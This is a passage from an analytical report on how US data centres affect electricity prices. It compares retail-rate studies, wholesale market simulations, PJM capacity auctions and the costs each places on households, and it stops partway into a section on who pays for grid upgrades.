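Another weakness is that state averages can hide local increases. If rates rose 20% at a utility serving 2% of a state's households, the average would rise by only about 0.4%. Watten and colleagues tested for effects from neighbouring states, but their instrument was so weak in that test that the confidence interval was unbounded.

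The study is fairly good evidence that data centres had not raised average state rates much by 2024, but weaker evidence that they had lowered rates.

### Prices before and after a data centre opens

A common alternative is a difference-in-differences comparison. Researchers measure how much prices change in places where a data centre opens and subtract the change in similar places without one. If prices rise by 1.5 cents per kWh in the first group and 1 cent in the second, the estimated effect is 0.5 cents. This method assumes that prices in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the data centres.

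In a Georgia Tech study described in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*, Yue and Zeng (2026) compared counties before and after their first data centre opened with similar counties that had none. Retail electricity prices rose by about 5% after the opening. On a rate of 14 cents per kWh, that would be 0.7 cents, or $70 a year for a household using 10,000 kWh.

Most utilities serve several counties, so Yue and Zeng could estimate the effect only where the utility's territory was local enough. The 5% therefore comes from an unusual group of places. A small utility has fewer customers to share the cost of a new substation, and one data centre can make up much of its demand. Yue and Zeng say the figure does not apply everywhere and was harder to estimate than the effects on jobs and wages.

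*Are Data Centers Raising Your Electric Bill?* (New Jersey State Policy Lab, 2026), by Kiran Garimella of Rutgers University, looks at household bills in much smaller areas. It covers 22,834 ZIP-code areas in 24 states from 2014 to 2024, and 2,277 data centres. The bill amounts are those households reported in a Census Bureau survey.

In the basic comparison, monthly bills were $2.09 higher in ZIP codes with a data centre, against an average bill of about $164. The difference was borderline statistically significant. When Garimella compared only places whose bills had been similar beforehand, it fell to $0.90 and was no longer significant. Allowing for changes in household income brought it to $1.84, which was also not significant.

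But comparing ZIP codes misses any increase that customers share across a utility's territory, so Garimella repeated the analysis for whole utility territories. Monthly bills rose by $0.35 when every utility counted equally and fell by $2.00 when utilities with more households were given more weight. Neither figure was distinguishable from zero.

Some ZIP codes did show higher bills four or five years after a data centre opened, about when one would expect rates to include the cost of new equipment. However, few places in the data could be followed for that long, and the delayed increase did not show up clearly at the utility level. The study also measures bills rather than rates, so an increase in household electricity use would look like an increase in prices.

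### Estimates for whole utilities

Two other groups used utilities' own prices. Researchers at MIT's Center for Energy and Environmental Policy Research studied 2010 to 2024 and estimated that the arrival of data centres raised retail rates by 2.7% on average and household rates by 2.1%, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). At the August 2026 household rate, 2.1% is nearly 0.4 cents per kWh.

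The MIT averages combine widely differing results. Rates rose 5.6% at investor-owned utilities, less at publicly owned ones, and not at all at cooperatives, which belong to their customers. The effect was also larger in states with deregulated generation. The researchers connect these differences to regulation, how utilities recover their costs and how close their systems are to their limits. The estimate's main weakness for this report is that it covers the effect of data centres' entry over 15 years, and for most of that time they were far smaller than today's AI campuses.

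Vishrut Rana, Christian Kaps and Serguei Netessine, of Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, used more recent data on 385 data centres, with additions between 2020 and 2025, and the 42 utilities that served them. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* that data centres raised household prices by $1.70 per MWh and industrial prices by $5.40.

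These increases equal 0.17 cents per kWh for households and 0.54 cents for industry. A household using 10,000 kWh a year would pay $17 more. Relative to August 2026 rates, the increase is about 1% for households and nearly 6% for industry. It accounts for about 4% of the rise in household prices over the period and 15% of the rise in industrial prices. Netessine told the Washington Post there was so far "no evidence that data centers increase prices all that much", according to Slashdot's *Do Data Centers Have a Smaller Effect on Electricity Prices* (2026).

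The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Watts Behind the AI Revolution* lists the project's methods as difference-in-differences and synthetic control. In a synthetic control, researchers combine several utilities without new data centres into a weighted average whose past prices closely match those of the utility they are studying. They use this average to estimate what prices there would have been without the data centres. The method works well if the prices would have kept matching without the data centres, but a storm or a rate case at one of the utilities can disrupt the match.

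Rana and colleagues found price increases associated with colocation centres, which rent space and equipment to other businesses, but no discernible increase from data centres associated with the big technology companies. The difference may not be due to ownership itself, because large technology companies may choose better-prepared utilities or sign contracts that cover more of the cost. With 42 utilities, it is hard to separate those explanations.

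Household prices rose less where the utility had experience with large industrial customers and already used its infrastructure more heavily. The second association is surprising, since heavily used equipment should have less spare capacity for a new customer. Perhaps those utilities were better at planning for large loads.

The industrial result is also hard to interpret because many utilities class data centres as industrial customers. The average industrial price can therefore include what data centres pay, so a rise in it does not always mean that existing factories pay more. Nordqvist notes that the authors received no research funding from the companies they discuss, and that Netessine held a part-time research role at Amazon until April 2026.

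### Comparisons based on fibre networks

Three more studies try to isolate variation in data centre growth that is unrelated to electricity prices. Two of them use a shift-share design, which combines a place's historical suitability for data centres with the industry's growth elsewhere. For example, a worldwide boom should bring more data centres to a county near an old fibre hub than to one far away, whatever happens to local electricity rates.

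Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, applied this to US counties from 1995 to 2020. They measured each county's suitability by its distance from long-haul fibre and its share of the country's urban college population in 1980. They multiplied these measures by the growth in data centre revenue in China and in the rest of the world outside the United States. In the May 2026 version of the paper, higher data centre revenue was associated with higher electricity prices at every time horizon they tested, with a coefficient of 0.009 for 1995 to 2020.

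When Alvarez and colleagues compare only counties within the same state, the coefficient falls to 0.001 and is no longer significant. The counties with many graduates in 1980 may have been in states where electricity became expensive for other reasons. Or data centres may have raised prices across whole utilities and states, in which case comparing counties within a state removes most of the effect. The data can't show which explanation is right.

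The size of the effect is also hard to interpret. Alvarez and colleagues treat their coefficients as proportional changes, so 0.009 would be about 0.9%. Yet they give the average county's price increase over the 25 years as 0.038, which would be less than 4%. US electricity prices actually rose by about half in that time, or a little under 4 cents per kWh. The figures therefore look like dollars per kWh rather than percentages, and 0.009 would then mean 0.9 cents, a much larger effect. (The authors use the inverse hyperbolic sine, a substitute for the logarithm that allows for zeros, and it leaves very small numbers almost unchanged.)

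In a later version, Alvarez and colleagues replaced the instrument with one based on where the terrain made long-distance fibre routes cheap to build and where data centres could connect to them. They still find that data centres raise electricity prices, but the increases appear later than the effects on jobs, which fits the slow pace of rate cases.

The largest estimate comes from Scalera, Bosetti and Pecci (2026), in *Large-Load Electricity Customers and Spillovers on Household Prices*. They also use a shift-share design based on older fibre networks, but focus on the surge in investment since AI arrived and match data centres to utilities' retail territories. They find that ten data centres raise electricity prices by 13%, and that a single hyperscale site, the very large kind that the biggest cloud companies use, raises them by 4%. The increase is larger for households than for businesses.

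These figures are useful because they cover the most relevant period and roughly the right geographic unit. But the AI boom coincided with high inflation, swings in gas prices and heavy spending on the grid. If utilities in fibre-rich areas were more exposed to any of these, the estimate would include price increases that data centres did not cause. A 13% effect is also hard to reconcile with the 1% that Rana and colleagues found for overlapping years, even allowing for the difference between ten data centres and the average addition.

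Feher, Garcia-Appendini and Mihet (2025), in *Is AI Trained on Public Money?*, found no detectable effect on local retail prices between 2010 and 2023. They combined an instrument for how attractive each location was with a difference-in-differences comparison based on data centres' energy use. In the regional model they fitted to these results, larger increases in demand could still raise household bills noticeably unless regulation or outside supply offset the effect.

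### Where the disagreement comes from

Some of the estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Watten and colleagues estimate the effect of doubling a state's data-centre capacity, Yue and Zeng the effect of a county's first data centre, and Scalera and colleagues the effect of ten data centres. Doubling could mean adding 10 MW in one state and 2,000 MW in another. These estimates can't be reliably converted into one another.

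The period studied also matters. In the 2010s most regions had slow growth and spare capacity, and theory predicts stable or falling rates under those conditions. Studies that rely mainly on those years find little or no increase more often than studies of the AI boom do. But the period can't explain all of the disagreement, since Rana and colleagues cover years up to 2025 and still find only a small effect on households.

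The size of the area studied can push estimates up or down. Statewide figures hide what happens at one small utility, and ZIP code figures miss an increase that a whole utility territory shares. Even among studies that use utility territories, estimates range from no effect to 13%. Territory-wide averages also hide differences between households. Cornell researchers found that poorer rural households carried a disproportionate share of the burden, according to CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026).

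The choice of comparison group probably matters more than any of these. Suppose a tight capacity market adds 1 cent per kWh to rates throughout PJM, and local costs add another 0.2 cents where a data centre opens. Comparing PJM areas with and without a new data centre gives an effect of 0.2 cents, even if demand from data centres caused the whole 1.2 cents. Comparisons within a country likewise miss any nationwide rise in gas or transformer prices that data centres cause. Watten and colleagues acknowledge that their results exclude national effects, although they expect the effect on gas prices to have been small.

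A retail study with a small result therefore does not contradict a wholesale study with a large one, such as that of Kay and colleagues. The retail study may have subtracted the increase that the wholesale study measured.

The effect of market structure is harder to isolate. The MIT researchers find larger effects where generation is deregulated, which fits the theory, since customers there are more exposed to wholesale prices. Scalera and colleagues find that competition between retailers may reduce the effect, although many states have both deregulated generation and retail competition. Watten and colleagues include only customers who buy energy and delivery from the same company, who account for 93% of household sales. The other 7% of sales are in restructured markets, where the effect might be largest.

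Studies also disagree about how a utility's ownership affects the result. MIT researchers found that rates rose most at investor-owned utilities, and Scalera and colleagues similarly report that non-profit utilities may soften the effect. But according to NCEA's *Rising Electricity Rates*, University of Southern California researchers found small increases mainly at cooperatives and municipal utilities and none at investor-owned ones. Until someone explains this disagreement, a utility's ownership is not a reliable predictor of what will happen to its rates.

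### Why past data say little about the largest new loads

In the EPRI data, companies added 21.3 GW over ten years, only slightly more than the 17.4 GW of new grid connections that Smith and colleagues expect every year until 2030. The first figure covers computing equipment and the second covers grid capacity, so they are not quite the same measure, but the change in scale is clear. Most of the data centres in Garimella's sample date from before the AI boom. Some campuses that developers now plan would draw hundreds of megawatts, and a few would approach a gigawatt.

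An estimate from smaller sites applies to very large campuses only if the effect on prices grows in proportion to size. It may not, because a 30 MW data centre can often use spare capacity, while a 1,000 MW campus may need a new transmission line and power plant. Watten and colleagues warn that shortages of turbines and transformers could reverse their result.

Timing can also cause these studies to miss price increases. The cost of a line that a utility started building in 2024 may not enter rates until several years later, after all of these data end. Market prices, by contrast, can change before a data centre opens, because capacity auctions respond to demand forecasts. Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues say that proposed data centres have already raised prices in PJM. A study that compares prices before and after a data centre opens would include such an increase in its baseline and so understate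 the effect.

Some states now require large customers to sign long contracts or pay minimum bills, but few of the data centres in these studies opened under such terms. Where these rules work, future price increases could therefore be smaller than past ones. The table shows what each study compared and found.

| Study | Data | Comparison | Effect on rates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues | States, 2019–2024 | Fast-growing and slow-growing states | Lower prices where demand grew | Selection bias |
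| Pyle and Simmons | States, 2015–2025 | States by sales growth and number of data centres | No significant link with data centres | Selection bias; ignores size of sites |
| Watten and colleagues | States, 2015–2024 | States in the same region, using highway mileage | Households: −3.5% per doubling of capacity | Weak instrument; hides local effects |
| MIT researchers, as reported by EconoTimes | Utilities, 2010–2024 | Effect of data centres' entry | All customers: +2.7%; households: +2.1% | Mostly covers years with smaller sites |
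| Rana and colleagues, as reported by Nordqvist | 42 utilities, 2020–2025 | Estimated prices without the additions | Households: +0.17 cents per kWh; industry: +0.54 cents | Few utilities; ownership and contracts hard to separate |
| Yue and Zeng | Counties with local utilities | Before and after the first data centre | About +5% | Unusual group of counties |
| Garimella, in New Jersey State Policy Lab | ZIP codes and utilities, 2014–2024 | Places with and without a data centre | No robust effect on household bills | Measures bills, not rates |
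| Alvarez and colleagues, May 2026 version | Counties, 1995–2020 | Counties by suitability for data centres | Increase, of uncertain size | Disappears within states |
| Scalera and colleagues | Utility territories, AI boom | Territories by older fibre networks | +13% for ten data centres; +4% for one hyperscale site | Other costs rose in the same years |
| Feher and colleagues | Local prices, 2010–2023 | Places by attractiveness and energy use | No detectable effect | Ends before the largest sites opened |

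## Wholesale energy and capacity prices: market records and simulations

Comparisons between utilities miss any price rise that a whole market shares. To estimate such a rise, researchers simulate the wholesale market with and without data centres. Most of the estimated effects on energy prices are modest. The effect on capacity prices in PJM is much larger, and nearly all of it comes from data centres that did not yet exist when PJM held the auctions.

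### How a full line raises prices on one side

The most expensive plant needed each hour sets the energy price, so a new data centre's effect depends on how much more the next plant costs to run. In 2025 the average US coal unit cost $31 per MWh to run, the average gas unit $47 and the average oil unit $356, according to Kay and colleagues, economists at the Dallas Fed and the University of California, Davis. Gas units alone ranged from $14 to $558. Extra demand may bring in another efficient gas plant at almost the same cost in a mild hour, but an old oil-fired plant at a much higher cost on a very hot afternoon.

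Transmission lines matter as well. Suppose a city uses 900 MW and imports all of it, at $30 per MWh, over a line that can carry 1,000 MW. A 300 MW data centre opens in the city. The line fills up, and a local plant that costs $60 per MWh has to supply the remaining 200 MW. The price in the city rises to $60, while it stays at $30 at the other end of the line. The city's original customers pay $27,000 more per hour, although using the local plant adds only $6,000 to the cost of generation. (Their utility may get part of the money back if it holds financial rights to the line's revenue.)

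Grid operators divide the price at each node into three parts:

price at a node = energy + congestion + losses

The energy part of the price is the same across the market. Congestion is the extra cost caused by full lines, and losses are the power that turns to heat in the lines.

### The Dallas Fed simulation

Kay and colleagues simulated the US grid hour by hour from January 2021 to September 2025. They included nearly every coal, gas and oil unit above 25 MW and estimated its running cost:

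running cost = fuel used per MWh × fuel price + operating costs + pollution permits

For each region and hour, the simulation starts with the demand left after subtracting the actual output of nuclear, wind, solar and hydroelectric plants. It then finds the cheapest set of generating units that could meet that demand. The simulated price is the cost of supplying one more MWh. A second run leaves out the data centres' demand, and the difference between the two prices is the estimated effect of the data centres.

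Data centre owners don't publish how much power they use, and a third of the sites in the study's data don't even report a maximum. The researchers therefore had to guess, and ran four cases. In the highest, every data centre runs at full power all the time, which they consider very unlikely. Two middle cases use industry averages, with demand either spread evenly over the day or concentrated in business hours. The lowest case halves the demand in the evenly spread case.

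In the March 2026 version of the study, data centres had raised wholesale prices by 2% to 6% nationally. By the third quarter of 2025 this came to between $0.50 and $2.00 per MWh, or at most 0.2 cents per kWh. In the region that includes Virginia and the Carolinas, the middle cases gave about $5 per MWh, an increase of more than 10%. The Pacific Northwest followed with about $4. In Texas, which had the second-largest amount of data centre capacity, the effect was below $1, probably because developers there had built so many new plants. (Simulations of the projects announced for Texas give a much larger effect by 2030.)

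The national effect peaked at $1 to $5 per MWh in the summer of 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up gas prices. When extra demand brings in a less efficient gas plant, electricity prices rise more if gas is expensive, so the effects of data centres and gas prices do not simply add up.

Kay and colleagues held fixed which plants existed, when they were out of service, how much nuclear and renewable plants produced, and how much power flowed between regions. They therefore estimated what would have happened if data centres had suddenly vanished, not if they had never been built. Without data centres, investors might have built fewer plants and closed more of the old ones, so the long-run effect on prices is probably smaller. The fixed flows also exaggerate the local effect in regions that import power and understate it in regions that export it. The model leaves out start-up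 costs and any attempt by generators to push prices up. Its simulated output for individual units matches actual output fairly well over a year (a correlation of 0.86) but less well hour by hour (0.63), so the averages are more reliable than the price in any particular hour.

### Who receives the extra money

Kay and colleagues estimate that, at the simulated prices, data centres added $34.4 billion to the value of coal, gas and oil generation over the period. Of this, $21.8 billion covered extra running costs. The other $12.6 billion was a gain for generators whose costs were below the new price, and the study describes it as a transfer from wholesale buyers to suppliers.

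However, more than half of that transfer is hypothetical. About $7.0 billion of it arises in areas with vertically integrated utilities, where customers pay for the plants' actual costs and there is often no market price. Kay and colleagues expect regulation to return that money to customers eventually. In restructured markets the transfer was $5.6 billion, but that figure is too low because it leaves out nuclear, wind and hydroelectric plants, which can also earn the higher market price.

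### The October revision

In October 2026 Kay and colleagues published a new version that fixes the most obvious weakness by letting power flow between 23 regional markets, up to the capacity of the lines that join them. The estimated effect by 2025 rose to 6.9% nationally and 15.0% in northern Virginia. Roughly half of the increase in payments to generators was a transfer.

Electricity trade also raises prices in regions with few data centres. *Data centers raise Southwest power costs, study finds* (Willis, 2026) reports an estimated 8.6% increase for Arizona and New Mexico, and an Italian article by Info Data (2026) gives 15.4% as the highest regional figure. Customers in the places without data centres that retail studies use for comparison may therefore have been paying more too.

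The projections for 2028, by contrast, fell between the March and October versions. In the March version, projected wholesale prices rose by about 50% if every announced data centre opened and ran constantly, and by about 20% under more moderate assumptions. In the October version, the increase is 12.3% in the authors' preferred scenario. Such a large change within seven months is a reason to treat any single projection with caution. All of them depend on how many announced projects open and how quickly developers build new supply. In the March version, generation costs rose considerably more if developers built no new wind farms and only a quarter or half of the planned solar capacity.

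Location also makes a large difference. Kay and colleagues calculated where data centres would have used power in 2024 and 2025 if they had been located solely to minimise the cost of running existing power plants. Texas would have had about 49% of the computing, rather than 12%, and the region that includes Virginia would have had less than 1%, rather than 39%. Developers had other reasons to choose Virginia, such as its fibre connections, but other electricity buyers in the region bear some of the cost of that choice.

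### Recorded prices near new data centres

Angela Ryu and Shon Hiatt, of the University of Southern California, used recorded wholesale prices from 2020 to 2025 instead of a simulation. They compared prices before and after data centres opened with prices at similar places without data centres. Hiatt co-wrote an article for NCEA, a think tank, that summarises the study.

In California, congestion costs at nodes rose by $2.30 per MWh in the year after a node's first data centre opened. The average rise over all openings, including later ones at the same node, was $1.45 per MWh. This fits the example of the full line. Households would hardly notice the increase, because utilities average their costs over many nodes.

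Ryu and Hiatt also studied 55 larger pricing zones in Texas, PJM and two markets in the central United States. Wholesale prices there rose by $3.44 per MWh in the year after a data centre opened. The energy component rose by $5.43, while congestion and losses did not change significantly.

The zone result is harder to trust. PJM, for example, sets a single energy component for its whole market, so that component can't differ between two PJM zones in the same hour. The $5.43 must come largely from comparing different markets or periods, which makes it more likely that other causes, such as weather and plant closures, contributed to it. Ryu and Hiatt adjusted for the national benchmark gas price, but regional gas prices can diverge from it.

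Doubling a utility's data centre capacity was associated with a 0.62% rise in retail prices for households, or about $1 per MWh, which adds $10 a year for a household using 10,000 kWh. Ryu and Hiatt say this association does not prove cause. They also note that most grids still had adequate reserves in those years, and that the effects could grow as reserves shrink.

### Why a small shortage moves PJM's capacity price so much

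Reserves in PJM have since shrunk, and the cost appears in its capacity auctions. PJM forecasts peak demand, adds a reserve, and draws a demand curve that sets a higher price when capacity is scarce. Power plant owners offer capacity, as do customers willing to cut their use when PJM asks. All the capacity sold earns the price at which the offers meet the curve, in dollars per megawatt per day, for a year that starts in June.

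The capacity demand curve is steep because PJM needs a certain reserve and has little use for more. Supply barely responds to price in the short run, because most existing plants are already in the auction and new ones take years to build. For example, if the price rises by $50 per MW-day for every 1,000 MW of shortage, and data centres add 2,000 MW to the forecast while nobody builds a plant, the price rises by $100 per MW-day. Buyers of 135,000 MW then pay $4.9 billion more a year because of a 1.5% increase in demand.

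Something similar happened between the auctions for 2024/25 and 2025/26. Plants and flexible customers offered about 8,500 MW more than PJM bought in the first auction but only 1,000 MW more in the second, and the price rose from $28.92 to $269.92. These figures and those in the table come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026), which covers the latest auction, held in July 2026.

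| Year from June | Price ($ per MW-day) | Simulated price without temporary cap | Reserve bought | Reserve target | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | 28.92 | No cap | 21.7% | 17.7% | $2.2bn |
| 2025/26 | 269.92 | No cap | 18.6% | 17.8% | $14.7bn |
| 2026/27 | 329.17 | 388.57 | 18.9% | 18.6% | $16.1bn |
| 2027/28 | 333.44 | 529.80 | 14.4% | 20.0% | $16.4bn |
| 2028/29 | 325.00 | 554.72 | 14.4% | 20.0% | $16.4bn |

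Part of the ninefold jump was a recovery from an unusually low starting price of $28.92. Capacity had cost $164.77 for 2018/19 and $140 for 2021/22. The total cost also rose because demand in the territory of Dominion, Virginia's largest utility, returned to the auction in 2025/26 after several years under a separate arrangement. Customers pay less than the totals suggest, since some utilities own plants or have contracts that offset the auction price.

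The temporary cap came from an agreement between PJM and Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania. It now covers four auctions, according to the American Public Power Association, and the three held so far all cleared at the cap. PJM estimates that the newest auction would have cost $13.3 billion more without it. PJM's independent market monitor estimated that the cap saved $13.1 billion in the previous two auctions, Utility Dive reported.

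The price cap made almost no difference to how much capacity was available in July. When PJM reran the auction without the cap, buyers got only 77 MW more, because PJM had already accepted nearly everything on offer. PJM points out that owners might have made different offers if there had been no cap, and that a cap can reduce investment. Any harm is therefore more likely to appear in later auctions, if lower prices discourage the new plants that PJM needs.

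Even without the temporary cap, PJM's new demand curve has a maximum price of about $550. The simulated price of $554.72 is roughly that maximum, because with so little spare capacity the price rises to whatever limit the rules set.

### The auctions rerun without data centres

Monitoring Analytics, the market monitor, has estimated how much of each auction's cost was due to data centres. It removed existing and forecast data centres from the demand forecast and recalculated the result. For 2026/27, this meant removing nearly 12,000 MW, according to E&E News' *Data center boom sparks sticker shock for PJM ratepayers*.

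| Year from June | Cost due to data centres | Share of total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | $9.3bn | 63% |
| 2026/27 | $7.3bn | 45% |
| 2027/28 | $6.5bn | 40% |
| 2028/29 | $6.3bn | 38% |

The first figure comes from Axios' *Electricity costs rise amid data center boom* (2025) and the second from Bloomberg's *Largest US Grid Costs Rose $7.3 Billion Due to Data Centers* (2025). The third is the result of subtracting those two from the $23.1 billion that Utility Dive (2026) reported for the first three auctions. Joseph Bowring, president of Monitoring Analytics, gave Utility Dive the fourth figure and the total for all four auctions, which was $29.4 billion, or 46% of their cost.

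Some news reports say that data centres made up 45% of the cost for 2026/27, and others say that they increased it by 82%. Both are correct ways to express the same $7.3 billion estimate, which is 45% of the total with data centres and about 82% of the total without them.

Since 2026/27 the cap has held down the actual price, which has also narrowed the gap between the actual auction and the rerun. The falling share therefore does not mean that data centres matter less. Without the cap, the newest auction would have cost $29.7 billion, and data centres' share would presumably have been much larger.

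Most of the cost comes from data centres that did not yet exist. For 2027/28, forecast data centres raised the cost by 61% and existing ones by 4%, according to figures from the monitor in the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026). The association also says that unbuilt data centres could cost customers $47 billion over three years, but that is the price of all the capacity in three auctions. Energy Central's *Data centers were 40% of PJM capacity costs in last auction* puts the cost of data centres beyond existing demand at $21.3 billion over the same three auctions.

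PJM has to secure capacity before future customers arrive, so buying it for them is not in itself a mistake. But industry analysts at SemiAnalysis object that the auction's price depends on one organisation's forecast, and that an error in that forecast can cost billions of dollars.

### How much blame other causes share

Beer and colleagues reach a lower figure than the monitor. They found that demand growth, mainly from data centres, caused about half of the price rise between the 2024/25 and 2025/26 auctions, and that changes in market rules, plant retirements and other factors caused the rest. The data centre industry paid for their paper, but differences in method also help explain the lower figure.

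Suppose a grid has 3,000 MW to spare. Data centres then add 3,000 MW of demand, and owners close 3,000 MW of old plants. Either change alone would have left just enough capacity, but together they leave the grid 3,000 MW short, and the price rises sharply. Rerunning the market without one of the changes would eliminate the shortage, so this method would attribute the whole shortage to whichever change was removed. The monitor's method resembles a rerun without the data centres. Beer and colleagues divide the price increase among its causes so that the shares add up to 100%. No calculation can determine which division is correct, because the increase needed both causes.

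The rerun is still useful for deciding who should pay, because it estimates how much less other customers would have paid if the forecast had left out data centres, with the same plants and rules. This doesn't mean that data centres are the only thing worth fixing.

In 2025/26, PJM began using a stricter method of accreditation, which sets the share of a plant's full capacity that counts towards the reserve. Generators could sell about 96% of the capacity they offered in the previous auction, and 79% after the change. PJM also restated its own requirement in the new units, so the change did not create a shortage of that size. But the old and new megawatts are not comparable, so a simple before-and-after count of capacity in PJM is misleading. In the newest auction, gas capacity rose by 5,550 MW, largely because PJM counted a larger share of gas plants' capacity.

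PJM has also raised its reserve target from 17.7% to 20.0% since 2024/25. Under the old target, the newest auction would still have fallen short, by about 3.3 percentage points instead of 5.6, so the higher target explains only part of the shortage.

Coal capacity fell by about 3,500 MW between PJM's last two auctions, mainly because owners plan to close plants. The demand forecast rose by 1,375 MW, largely because of new large customers, so retirements were the bigger problem that year. Over a longer period, demand growth matters more. PJM expects its summer peak to grow from 156 GW in 2026 to 183 GW in 2030, according to *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report by New Jersey's utility regulator.

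High prices have not yet produced many new plants. New plants and upgrades contributed 525 MW to the newest auction, or 0.4% of the capacity sold, so almost all of the $16.4 billion will go to existing plants. Some of that money may be well spent if it leads owners to keep old plants open.

PJM's slow process for connecting new plants, which critics often blame, is only part of the explanation. PJM (2025) reported that it had already approved more than 46,000 MW that developers had not built, and attributed this to permits, supply chains and the changing economics of projects. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* similarly attributes the first shortage to data centre demand combined with supply-chain problems. PJM has an interest in pointing to causes outside its control, but the scarcity of turbines and transformers is well documented.

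The auction's design also discourages investment, because it guarantees a price for only one year, while an investor needs decades to recover the cost of a power plant. Lahvis and colleagues add that investors don't know how many data centres will arrive or what rules will govern future auctions. The last two auctions took place less than two years before the capacity year, instead of the usual three years or more, and few developers can start and finish a large plant in that time. Lahvis and colleagues conclude that higher prices alone will not solve the problem at the lowest cost, and PJM has said that its present design can't secure enough capacity.

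### PJM's emergency purchase of new capacity

PJM's rules require a "backstop" auction if three regular auctions in a row fall more than one percentage point short of the reserve target. Two have now done so, and PJM decided not to wait for the third. As of July 2026, according to Utility Dive, its board planned to seek federal approval that month and hold a one-time auction in September. PJM's staff proposed buying about 6.8 GW, the size of the latest shortage.

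At $555 per MW-day, close to the uncapped price in PJM's simulation, this capacity would cost $1.4 billion a year, or about $21 billion over a 15-year contract. If all buyers shared the cost, their capacity costs would rise by about 8%, although the extra supply might lower the price in the regular auctions. If only data centres paid, households would benefit from the extra supply without paying for it.

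Under the plan with the most support among PJM's members, utilities and other suppliers would ask PJM to buy a specific amount of capacity for them. Data centres might be able to do so directly. Suppliers that asked for none would not bear the cost. But a utility that asked for capacity on behalf of data centres could still spread the cost over its other customers, unless state regulators prevented it.

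Bowring proposes a stricter separation, in which data centres contract for their own generation and PJM holds separate auctions, with 15-year contracts, for those that can't. The regular auction would then exclude their uncertain demand. Several large technology companies have promised to protect other customers from price increases, but Bowring says they can't keep that promise under PJM's current rules, because everyone in the auction pays the same price. His proposal would protect other customers only if the data centres bought additional supply instead of capacity from existing plants.

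Lahvis and colleagues also want data centres to bear the costs and risks of serving them, and warn that long contracts could leave existing customers with new liabilities. One market observer quoted by Utility Dive fears an "intervention doom loop", in which each cap or special purchase makes private investors more reluctant to build, which leads to another intervention.

### How much reaches a household, and when

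For a household whose supplier buys everything at market prices, $10 per MWh of energy is 1 cent per kWh, or $100 a year for 10,000 kWh. The capacity cost depends on the household's use at the peak. The table assumes that the supplier must buy 2.5 kW of capacity for the household.

| Change in wholesale price | Cents per kWh | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| National energy price, March simulation: +$0.50 to $2.00 per MWh | 0.05–0.2 | $5–20 |
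| Energy price in Virginia region, March simulation: +$5 per MWh | 0.5 | $50 |
| PJM capacity price: from $28.92 to $325 per MW-day | 2.7 | $270 |
| The part of the $325 due to data centres (38%) | 1.1 | about $110 |

Many households are less exposed than this. Most customers in Virginia, for example, avoid part of the increase because their utilities own power plants. Households in New Jersey are close to fully exposed, because the state's utilities own little generation and its suppliers buy capacity through PJM. The average electricity bill there rose 17% to 20% in 2025, which Lahvis and colleagues attribute partly to capacity prices. For the household in the table, the rise in the capacity price from $28.92 to $269.92 would cost $220 a year, or about 12% of an $1,800 bill.

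The monthly capacity charge for an industrial customer that uses 10 MW will rise from about $6,000 in 2024 to roughly $70,000 in 2028, according to an energy company executive quoted by Utility Dive.

Capacity is still not the largest part of the wholesale bill. The total cost of wholesale power in PJM rose by 54% in 2025, to $67 billion. Based on the shares Utility Dive reported, energy accounted for nearly 60% of that increase and capacity for about a third. Energy costs rose by 51% in 2025 alone, while Kay and colleagues estimate that all the data centres ever built had raised prices in northern Virginia by 15%. Other causes, such as gas prices, must therefore explain most of the rise in energy costs. In the first quarter of 2026, the total cost per MWh was 75.5% higher than a year earlier, according to *Datacenters slurping juice help drive 75% jump in PJM power prices* (2026).

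To estimate the national effect on retail prices, Kay and colleagues assume that energy makes up half of the retail price and that wholesale increases reach customers in full within a year. A 6% wholesale increase would then raise retail prices by 3%. That looks too high, because a 6% increase in their model is about $2 per MWh, or 0.2 cents per kWh, which is roughly 1% of the average household rate. The 50% energy share probably includes the cost of owning power plants, which does not automatically rise with the price of energy.

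The same doubt may apply to *Data Center Boom Expected to Raise Electricity Component of PCE Inflation* (Kay, Kilian and Taylor, 2026), if they used the same conversion. They expect data centres to add 0.04 to 0.13 percentage points to US inflation in 2030. Electricity makes up about 1.27% of consumer spending, so electricity prices would rise by an extra 3% to 10% that year.

How soon higher wholesale prices raise a household's bill depends on how its supplier buys power. Customers whose rates follow the market pay more almost immediately. If the supplier has fixed-price contracts, bills rise as those contracts expire. A vertically integrated utility usually needs its regulator's approval to pass on higher costs.

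PJM sets capacity prices about one to two years before they take effect. It held the auction for 2025/26 in July 2024, and customers began paying the resulting price in June 2025. The price from the July 2026 auction takes effect in June 2028. Smaller follow-up auctions can adjust how much capacity suppliers buy, but PJM has already set the main price until May 2029. Even if developers cancelled half of their planned data centres, households would still pay capacity prices based on the old forecasts until then.

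## Grid upgrades: who has paid for new lines and substations

A data centre needs lines and substations as well as power plants. Some of these lines and substations serve only the data centre, so the utility can charge the data centre for them directly. The rest strengthen the shared network, and their cost usually goes into everyone's rates. Two recent estimates put the amount passed on to other customers in the billions of dollars. Whether those customers are worse off also depends on how much data centres pay towards the cost of the existing grid.

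### Connections and reinforcement

A connection is the equipment, typically a substation and a short line, that joins a data centre to the nearest suitable point on the grid. Nobody would have built it without the data centre, so its cost is easy to attribute.

Reinforcement, which regulators call a network upgrade, is work elsewhere on the grid that lets it carry more power, such as adding a second circuit to a line 100 miles away. Electricity spreads over every available path, so many customers use that line, and several may have helped to fill it. Suppose ten years of ordinary growth have brought a line to 95% of its limit, and a data centre takes it to 102%. As with the capacity shortage in PJM, the overload required both the earlier growth and the data centre, so no calculation can settle how much of the cost is due to the data centre.

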